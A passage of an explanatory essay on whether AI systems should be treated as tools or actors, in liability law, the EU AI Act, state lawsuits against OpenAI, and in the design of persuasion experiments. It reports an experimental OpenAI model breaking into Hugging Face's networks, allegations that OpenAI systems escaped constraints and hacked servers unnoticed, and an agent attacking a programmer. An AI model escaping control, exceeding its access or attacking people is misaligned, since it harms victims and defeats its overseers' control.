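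The EU's AI Act instead gives companies duties before anything goes wrong. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or have one developed and market it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. For "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, a provider must manage risks, test the system, document it and make human oversight possible. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and check that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. A deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

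Under this division, a regulator does not have to settle whether the vendor or the employer caused hiring software to shut out older applicants. If the vendor failed to test for the problem and the employer failed to monitor the results, each has breached its own duty.

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of products the EU already regulates (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until December 2027, a rejected job applicant has to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

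The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it now counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. This comes close to rejecting the excuse of Matthias's lift manufacturer, that the lifts had changed their own settings.

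A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows it is likely and the system's technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or an applicant who lost a job. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

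Some US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A company in these states could not plausibly claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. But these laws do not create a duty for anyone or determine who pays when a chatbot causes a loss.

### What the states and OpenAI name as the cause

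On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the suits are separate but coordinated, with the same lawyers and long identical passages. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to harm themselves or others. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states have yet to prove any of these allegations.

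Officials sometimes talk publicly as though a chatbot were a party to a dispute. WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* quotes Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, saying that "Sam Altman and ChatGPT have chosen the AI race" over children's safety. But the defendants in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) are five OpenAI entities and Altman, the chief executive. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave advice on murder and encouraged suicide, but each of its ten counts depends on something the company or Altman did or failed to do.

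Florida's negligence counts are based on the defendants' failure to test ChatGPT properly and warn users, but in its defective design count the state blames the product itself. It argues that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary users would expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that a safer design was feasible. Yet Florida's examples of a better "design" include listening to OpenAI's own scientists and keeping the company's safety teams. These are managers' decisions, not features of a chatbot, so even the claim about the product is partly about the people behind it.

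Florida also alleges that OpenAI deceived people by giving ChatGPT first-person pronouns and emotive language, so that it seemed to have human qualities. On this theory, the chatbot's resemblance to a person counts as the company's conduct toward its customers.

In response to the eight states, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and protections for teenagers, and added that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Its arguments about causation are clearer in private suits over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI also argued that it could not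 have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

| Claim | Cause it names | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, negligence | Careless testing and release | Proper tests would have revealed the danger, and acting on them would have prevented harm |
| Florida, defective design | ChatGPT's design | A feasible alternative would have led to fewer harmful conversations |
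| Florida, deception | OpenAI's advertising and ChatGPT's human-like manner | People trusted ChatGPT more than they would have if OpenAI had been frank about its limits |
| OpenAI, in the shooting suits | The gunman | He would have acted in much the same way with information from elsewhere |

OpenAI's description is close to the tool account, because it assigns the crime to the person who used the information. Hart and Honoré's principle that a free, deliberate and informed act displaces an earlier cause also supports this description. The principle applies more easily to a gunman than to a suicidal teenager, whose choice may be neither free nor informed. Even for the gunman, the case for the tool account depends on what ChatGPT wrote. If it only supplied facts that any search engine would have found, replacing it would have changed little. If it encouraged him, as one plaintiff alleges,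 replacing it might have changed a lot.

California's AB 316 would not stop OpenAI from making these arguments, even in a California court. OpenAI disputes what caused the shooting, what it could have foreseen and who was at fault. Companies commonly make such arguments, and the statute expressly allows evidence on all three. The law bans the argument that an AI acted by itself, which companies rarely make and OpenAI is not making about ChatGPT.

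The dispute changes when no harmful user is involved. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026), written on behalf of 15 states, says OpenAI "unleashed" a model that "gained unauthorized access" to several networks. In this wording, OpenAI is responsible for the release, and the model did the hacking.

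In September, Florida went further and asked a court for an emergency order. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that the state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge. That lack of knowledge helps Florida argue that OpenAI monitored its systems carelessly, but makes it harder to argue that OpenAI knew what a particular system was doing. The eight states try to address this problem by arguing that the risk from rogue agents was foreseeable, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI answered that a review of its misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident.

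Fortune also quotes Idaho's complaint, which blames the harm on OpenAI's "reckless behavior and ChatGPT's uniquely dangerous features and content". Idaho is one of the states that deny AI legal personhood, which is consistent with the complaint because naming a chatbot's features as a cause does not make the chatbot a person.

### The case for a fourth societal actor

*The Digital Gorilla* argues in detail for governing AI as an actor, and proposes counting some advanced AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises. States and companies have no feelings either, but lawmakers treat them as actors because of their position in society and their effects. On this view, the printing press amplified what people wanted to print, while AI systems exercise power directly when they screen job applicants, approve loans or select the information people see.

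The proposal is partly a reaction to fragmented rules. Lawmakers classify AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and each classification brings different laws that cover some harms and miss others. Product rules focus on when a system reaches the market, and rules based on individual rights let a person challenge a single decision. Neither kind of rule is well suited to effects that appear only in the aggregate.

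Suppose 300 employers use the same hiring model, which gives low scores to people who have taken time off work. Each employer rejects a handful of such applicants and can show that it followed the rules. A woman who spent five years caring for her father applies to all 300 and gets no interviews. Investigators who look at the employers one by one may find nothing wrong, but those who start from the model would ask how much power it has over the whole labour market. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends dividing power among the four actors through checks and balances, drawing on federalism and the separation of powers.

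Lawmakers could address much of this without adding a fourth actor. They could require the developer to measure the model's combined effect across all its customers and publish the result. That would keep attention on the model's behaviour while making a company answer for it. The comparison with states and companies is also weaker than it looks, because voters can remove a government and courts can fine a company, but an AI system has nothing comparable to lose, as Schmitz and Bryson pointed out.

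Others object that such language obscures human responsibility. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risked obscuring that responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He wanted to keep decisions about life, freedom and the use of force under human oversight, and called for institutions, especially international ones, to put familiar ethical principles into practice. The legal scholar Michael Duffy, whom the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes, similarly warned against ideas that might let those who profit from AI avoid liability for the harm it does.

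These objections are strongest against legal personhood, which *The Digital Gorilla* does not propose. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying whether the most sophisticated robots should one day become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. One attraction is that victims could claim from a robot's own insurance or fund without having to prove which company was at fault. But a separate legal person also protects the people behind it, as when a company can't pay its debts and its shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. If a business could set up an AI agent as a legal person with almost no assets, victims who sued the agent would collect almost nothing. The EU later made manufacturers liable instead.

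The Pope's objection applies less directly to a causal claim. If a dog bites a postman, nobody denies the dog's part in it, but a court may still order the owner to pay after hearing how the dog had behaved before and what provoked it. California's statute similarly stops a defendant from arguing in defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but it does not deny that an AI system can do so.

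Examining what an AI did can strengthen a case against people. A dog's owner is easier to blame if they knew it had bitten before, and proving that they knew requires a record of the dog's behaviour. Similarly, a lawyer trying to prove that a company ignored a danger needs to know how its system behaved in tests, how often it misbehaved after release and who received the reports.

### Remedies for systems, firms and users

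A court cannot usefully order a chatbot to do anything, so every remedy has to fall on a person or an organization. How the court describes the cause partly determines what the remedy requires of them.

If the problem is how a system behaves, the natural remedy is to control the system. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. Some of the eight states suing OpenAI want limits on self-improving models unless the company can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such controls can prevent harm instead of compensating for it afterwards. But somebody has to decide what counts as a demonstration of alignment, and a judge who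 orders one will depend on technical experts, some of whom may work for the defendant.

If the problem is how a company designs and sells its products, the remedies are duties on the company and payments for breaking them. Florida seeks damages, a ban on misleading safety claims, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. Companies can then choose the cheapest way to make their products safer, which they can judge better than a court. But the payment comes after the harm, and a large company may treat it as a cost of doing business. A settlement can also require changes. Fortune reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement.

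Describing AI as a tool supports penalties for people who misuse it, such as the $6 million fine for the recorded call that imitated Joe Biden's voice. X's warning to people who asked Grok for illegal images relied on the same idea. Such penalties do not help when the user is the victim, as in the allegations that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and are of little use when nobody wanted the result, as with Air Canada's chatbot.

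The three kinds of remedy can work together. A government trying to stop a chatbot from producing sexual images of children could prosecute the people who request them, fine a company that fails to block such requests, and have independent testers check whether the block works. The testers would need to study the chatbot as something with behaviour of its own, but only the users and the company would face penalties.

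Duties on the original developer are less effective when anyone can download a model and alter it. An order to block certain requests might bind the company that released the model, but a user could remove the block on a private computer. The person who removed it would be the more promising target, and the EU's rule on substantial modification partly covers this case. That person may be hard to find. MJ Rathbun's operator stayed anonymous, and a law that stops defendants from blaming autonomous AI does not help a victim who does not know whom to sue.

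## How the choice changes the design of a study

Researchers planning an experiment can decide what to vary, unlike the states suing OpenAI, which have to argue from past conversations. That decision largely determines whether the result will be about an AI system or about the people using it. If everyone who uses AI in an experiment uses the same model, the researchers can't tell how much that particular model mattered.

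Suppose two teams study the chatbots that campaigns use to text voters. One treats the chatbot as the campaign's tool, and the other treats it as an actor.

| Design decision | Chatbot as tool | Chatbot as actor |
|---|---|---|
| What the team randomizes | Which campaigns get a chatbot, or which instruction it receives | Which model texts each voter, under one fixed instruction |
| Comparison condition | Whatever the campaign would otherwise do, such as phoning voters | Another model, or a person in the same role |
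| What counts as one unit | A campaign | A model with its settings, observed in many conversations |
| Whose behaviour the team records | Campaign staff and voters | The model and voters |

The choice of unit limits how far a result applies. If 2,000 voters all talk with one model, the study has a large sample of voters but only one model. It can estimate that model's effect precisely, but it shows little about AI models in general, much as a trial with one teacher and 2,000 pupils would show little about teachers in general.

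Units can also affect one another. Causal studies usually assume that one unit's outcome does not depend on another's treatment, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) applies this assumption to AI models. Social media feeds often violate it because one recommender learns from all users' clicks, so changing some users' feeds can alter what others see. In offices, people without AI may get help from colleagues who have it, or open a chatbot themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends logging who actually uses AI and, where people are likely to share it, randomizing whole groups.

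A study needs at least two models to show whether the choice of AI system matters. Comparing one chatbot with no chatbot, or with human persuaders like Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters, can't show this. The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same interface, with the AI features switched off for one group, because a better screen layout may otherwise look like an effect of AI.

What researchers need to record depends on how much the model does once participants begin the study. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of visualizations, and two researchers compared them with experts' explanations before using them. Participants read the explanations but never interacted with the model, so the researchers could treat the text like a printed leaflet. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), a model served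 as participants' conversation partner and, separately, as their coach. Each person could receive different replies, and those replies are part of what needs explaining. *HARP* (2026) describes a platform on which researchers can set a live model's tone, response length and instructions and study how users communicate with it. If they record only what users do, they are treating the model as a tool, even if they call it an agent.

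### One label, many treatments

The effect of "AI" is more like that of surgery, which depends on who operates, than that of a pill with a fixed dose, although newspapers and some researchers write about it as if it were the latter. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, used surgery to explain what happens when one label covers treatments that work differently.

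Y(a, k) is the outcome a patient would have with treatment a in version k. If surgery is treatment 1 and a hospital has three surgeons, the patient has three possible outcomes under surgery, Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3). Researchers usually assume these are the same. If they differ, the patient has no single "outcome under surgery". Researchers could study each surgeon separately, but they may not know who operated on whom, and a patient who can't choose a surgeon may care more about the average across surgeons.

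A randomized trial can still estimate this average, but the answer depends on how the hospital assigns surgeons. The same is true of chatbots. Suppose model A moves opinion by 4 points and model B by 10, and 80 per cent of campaigns use A. The average effect of a campaign chatbot is

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 points.

If B became cheaper and 80 per cent of campaigns used it instead, the average would rise to 8.8, even though neither the models nor the voters had changed.

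VanderWeele and Hernán call a treatment in a particular version a "regime", and a treatment combined with whatever rule assigns its versions a "policy". A researcher who wants to know what happens when campaigns adopt chatbots needs to estimate the effect of a policy, because campaigns choose which model to use. To learn what model B does, the researcher needs to fix the version and estimate the effect of a regime.

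Outside experiments, the factors that determine which version people use can distort the estimate. VanderWeele and Hernán give the example of a health plan that affects both whether patients have surgery and which surgeon they get. A rich campaign may likewise be more likely to buy a chatbot and to buy a good one. Researchers comparing campaigns would have to adjust for money even if it affected voters in no other way. Assigning chatbots at random removes this problem.

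AI systems have many versions, which can be hard to tell apart. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), which is about AI that analyses studies, defines a version as the whole configuration, including the model, its settings, instructions and tools. Editing the prompt creates a new version, and so does a provider's update that leaves the model's name unchanged. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues) adds that the same model can behave differently on a company's website than through its programming interface, partly because the website may add hidden instructions.

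A single project can involve more than one version of an AI system. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* used GPT-4o for a validation study with 63 people and GPT-5.6 Sol for the main study with 128. The paper reports both versions, so readers can allow for the difference. When researchers don't report the versions they used, readers may be comparing what *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* calls "different treatments under the same label".

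The proportionality test applies to versions too, so not every version needs its own experiment. VanderWeele and Hernán note that a difference between versions may matter for one outcome and not for another. An update might leave a chatbot equally persuasive but make it less accurate, and researchers could ignore that update only if they were measuring opinion and not checking facts.

### Studying machines as animal behaviour researchers study animals

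*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed a field that would study intelligent machines as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". At the time, most people who studied the behaviour of AI systems had built those systems themselves, and they mainly checked whether a system did its intended job. Rahwan and colleagues wanted social and behavioural scientists to use experiments and statistics to study the rest of the systems' behaviour.

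They adapted four questions that the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about animals. For a video feed, the questions would be:

- **Mechanism:** How does the ranking system turn a viewer's clicks into the next recommendation?
- **Development:** Which data, design choices and feedback taught it to rank this way?
- **Function:** Why does the company keep it? A site that does not maximize engagement may lose out to one that does.
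- **Evolution:** Which parts did engineers take over from older systems, and why did those parts spread?

Answering the last three questions means studying engineers, companies and customers. So treating the feed as an actor in this sense still includes people in the explanation, and may bring in people whom a study of the feed's users would miss.

Rahwan and colleagues proposed a way to study machines, and they counted engineers' decisions among the sources of machine behaviour. They also stated that their approach does not imply that algorithms have independent agency or moral responsibility. The University of Konstanz's *Machine Behaviour unveiled in Nature* overstated their argument by summarizing it as the claim that AI systems "should no longer be viewed as human-made objects".

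"Machine Behaviour" distinguishes two ways to study an individual machine. In a within-machine study, researchers put one system in different conditions, for example by changing its instructions. In a between-machine study, they put several systems in the same condition. The paper also calls for research on groups of machines and on machines mixed with people. The counterfactual bots that followed YouTube's recommendations are an example of the last kind, because researchers used them to separate the system's behaviour from viewers' preferences.

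Since 2019, these methods seem to have spread further than the idea of a separate field. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the proposal as the basis for its chapter on agents' behaviour. Iyad Rahwan also worked on Feuerriegel and colleagues' checklist, which covers both studies of language models and studies that use them as instruments. Research on groups of machines has moved more slowly. According to *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), people know almost nothing about how machines interact with each other.

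Recording only what machines do can mislead researchers. Wikipedia's editing bots, one of the 2019 paper's own examples, appeared to be in conflict, but most of that apparent conflict turned out to be routine maintenance.

### Seven models and two instructions

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports two experiments that combine the within-machine and between-machine approaches. The researchers randomized both the model and its instruction to see how each changed the effect of the other. The experiments covered seven models, with 12,988 participants in August 2025 and 6,157 that November.

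The plain instruction was to persuade the participant, with no advice on how. The other was to rely on information, in the exact words that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025. The table shows how many percentage points participants in the second experiment shifted towards the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction | Difference |
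|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain instruction and the least persuasive with the information instruction. The margins of error range from about 5 to 11 points either way, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. But the first experiment showed the same pattern for GPT-4.1, whose effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7 when it received the information instruction.

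Averaging over models hides most of the differences between them. On the minimum wage, for example, models given the information instruction moved opinion by 14.0 points on average, and models given the plain one moved it by 13.7. Researchers who looked only at these averages might conclude that the information instruction made no difference, when it apparently made some models more persuasive and others less.

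The results also show why a finding from one model may not hold for the next. New models usually differ in training data and post-training, and can respond differently to the same words. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) argues that replication is most meaningful when independent teams run the same test on other model families and later versions. The benchmark was close to such a replication for the 2025 instruction, and the advantage found earlier did not hold overall.

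To look for an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies, and an assistant checked 100 of them. They were using one AI system as a tool to study others as actors. GPT-5 often plainly told people to take a concrete action, such as signing a petition, and opinions shifted more in conversations where this happened more. Citing sources and numbers was not linked to larger shifts. However, the researchers did not randomize the strategies, so the models may have suggested action more often to people they were already persuading.

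Comparing the models with human persuasion was harder. In the first experiment, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support by 13.5 points, while the models raised it by 20.3 on average. This comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between videos and chatbots, but it does not show that a model argues better than a person, because the video was shorter and could not respond to viewers. For the minimum wage, a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the video, so the researchers had to adjust an estimate from an earlier study.

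In one conversation in the second experiment, Claude declined to persuade the participant and discussed both sides. A researcher who sees the model as a tool would treat this as a participant who did not receive the treatment, while one who sees it as an actor would treat it as a finding about the model. The researchers reported it in a footnote, but a study of refusals would need to record them for every model.

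### Dividing the credit between a model and its instruction

Researchers may want to know what share of a chatbot's effect comes from the model and what share from the campaign that instructed it. In an invented experiment, models A and B from the earlier example receive either a neutral or a persuasive instruction. The table shows the resulting shift in attitudes, in points.

| | Model A | Model B | What B adds |
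|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral instruction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasive instruction | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| What persuasion adds | 4 | 9 | |

The total difference between model A with a neutral instruction and model B with a persuasive one is 10 points. If the campaign changes the instruction first, it gains 4 points, and switching to model B then adds 6. If it switches models first, it gains 1 point, and the new instruction adds 9. Both calculations are correct, but the model looks more important in the first and the instruction looks more important in the second.

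Averaging over the two orders gives the instruction

(4 + 9) ÷ 2 = 6.5 points,

and the model

(6 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points.

This looks like an objective division of credit, but it is a convention. Changing only the instruction yields 4 points and changing only the model yields 1. The other 5 appear only when the campaign changes both:

10 − 4 − 1 = 5.

Averaging gives each side half of those 5 points, but the data don't show how much belongs to each.

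The shares can even make no sense as parts of the total. In the benchmark, going from Grok 4 with the plain instruction to GPT-5 with the information instruction raised the effect by only 0.6 points, but the same averaging would assign about 3.7 points to the model and minus 3.1 to the instruction.

The table is more useful for answering questions that people actually face. A campaign that already uses the persuasive instruction would gain 6 points by switching to model B. A regulator who wants to know what a ban on persuasive instructions would achieve needs the instruction's effect with the model that campaigns use, which is 4 points for model A and 9 for model B. Researchers who tested only model A would not have discovered that the instruction could add more than 4 points.

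Testing whether the difference between two instructions depends on the model takes many participants, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own uncertainty. With the same number of people, the result is about twice as uncertain as a simple comparison of the two instructions. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many people, so the 2026 guidelines advise planning for about four times the sample.

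### What to report

Six facts about a study or an incident would let readers judge whether to name the AI system, the people behind it or both. The table lists these facts for the second persuasion experiment and for MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked the volunteer programmer Scott Shambaugh.

| Fact to report | Persuasion experiment | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | The researchers, who told the model which side to argue | The operator set the agent to work but denies commissioning the attack |
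| Who chose the means | The model, with advice in one condition | Apparently the agent |
| Model and version | Four named models, in November 2025 | Several models in rotation |
| Instructions | Published in full | Known only from the operator's account |
| Human alternatives | None in this experiment | A human contributor whose code was rejected |
| Who could have stopped it | The researchers, the companies supplying the models and participants, who could leave | The operator, who claims not to have read the post before publication |

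Feuerriegel and colleagues' 14-item checklist covers part of this, including the exact model, the prompts and how far people were involved in using it. Comparing the results with those of other models is optional, because the expert panel did not reach the required majority of more than two thirds. No item covers who set the system's goal or who could have stopped it. That makes sense because the checklist is designed mainly to make research transparent and repeatable, but readers who want to know who is accountable need both pieces of information.

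A longer list would not help if researchers ignored it. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that reports of medical trials of AI remain incomplete even though reporting guidelines exist. Researchers are more likely to follow a short list, particularly if journals require it.

The 2026 guidelines also suggest reporting a result in one sentence that gives the population, the AI condition, the effect size, the comparison and the period. For GPT-5, it might be: "Among people recruited through the survey platform Prolific in November 2025, a conversation with GPT-5 under the plain instruction moved opinion by an estimated 20.4 points immediately afterwards, compared with no such conversation." This is clumsier than "AI changes minds", but it makes clear that the finding is about one model and about opinions rather than votes.

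One objection is that researchers seldom know what developers decided. Commercial developers don't have to disclose changes to their models, and Rahwan and colleagues warned in 2019 that outsiders often see only a system's inputs and outputs. Investigating further can be legally risky, for example if researchers use fake accounts in breach of a platform's terms.

Most of the list does not require that access. Researchers know which instructions they gave, what human alternative they tested and, usually, which model name they requested. They can also state what they don't know. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), for example, states in its completed checklist that the number of parameters in the models is not reported and that the names used to request the models may later refer to something else. Researchers can look for unannounced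 updates by sending the same test questions throughout a study and checking whether the answers change.

Researchers also don't need any information from OpenAI or Anthropic to swap GPT-5 for Claude while keeping the instruction the same. To find out which of a developer's choices caused a difference in results, they can retrain a model with downloadable weights, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, though the result may not apply to a closed model.

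The objection is harder to answer when researchers want to identify a particular decision inside a company. Two companies' models differ in data, size and post-training, so swapping one for the other can't show which difference was responsible, let alone who approved it. Researchers would need internal records, which a court can sometimes demand when they can't. Without those records, the accurate entry under "who could have stopped it" may be "someone at the developer, identity unknown". Leaving the entry blank could suggest that nobody had the power to intervene.
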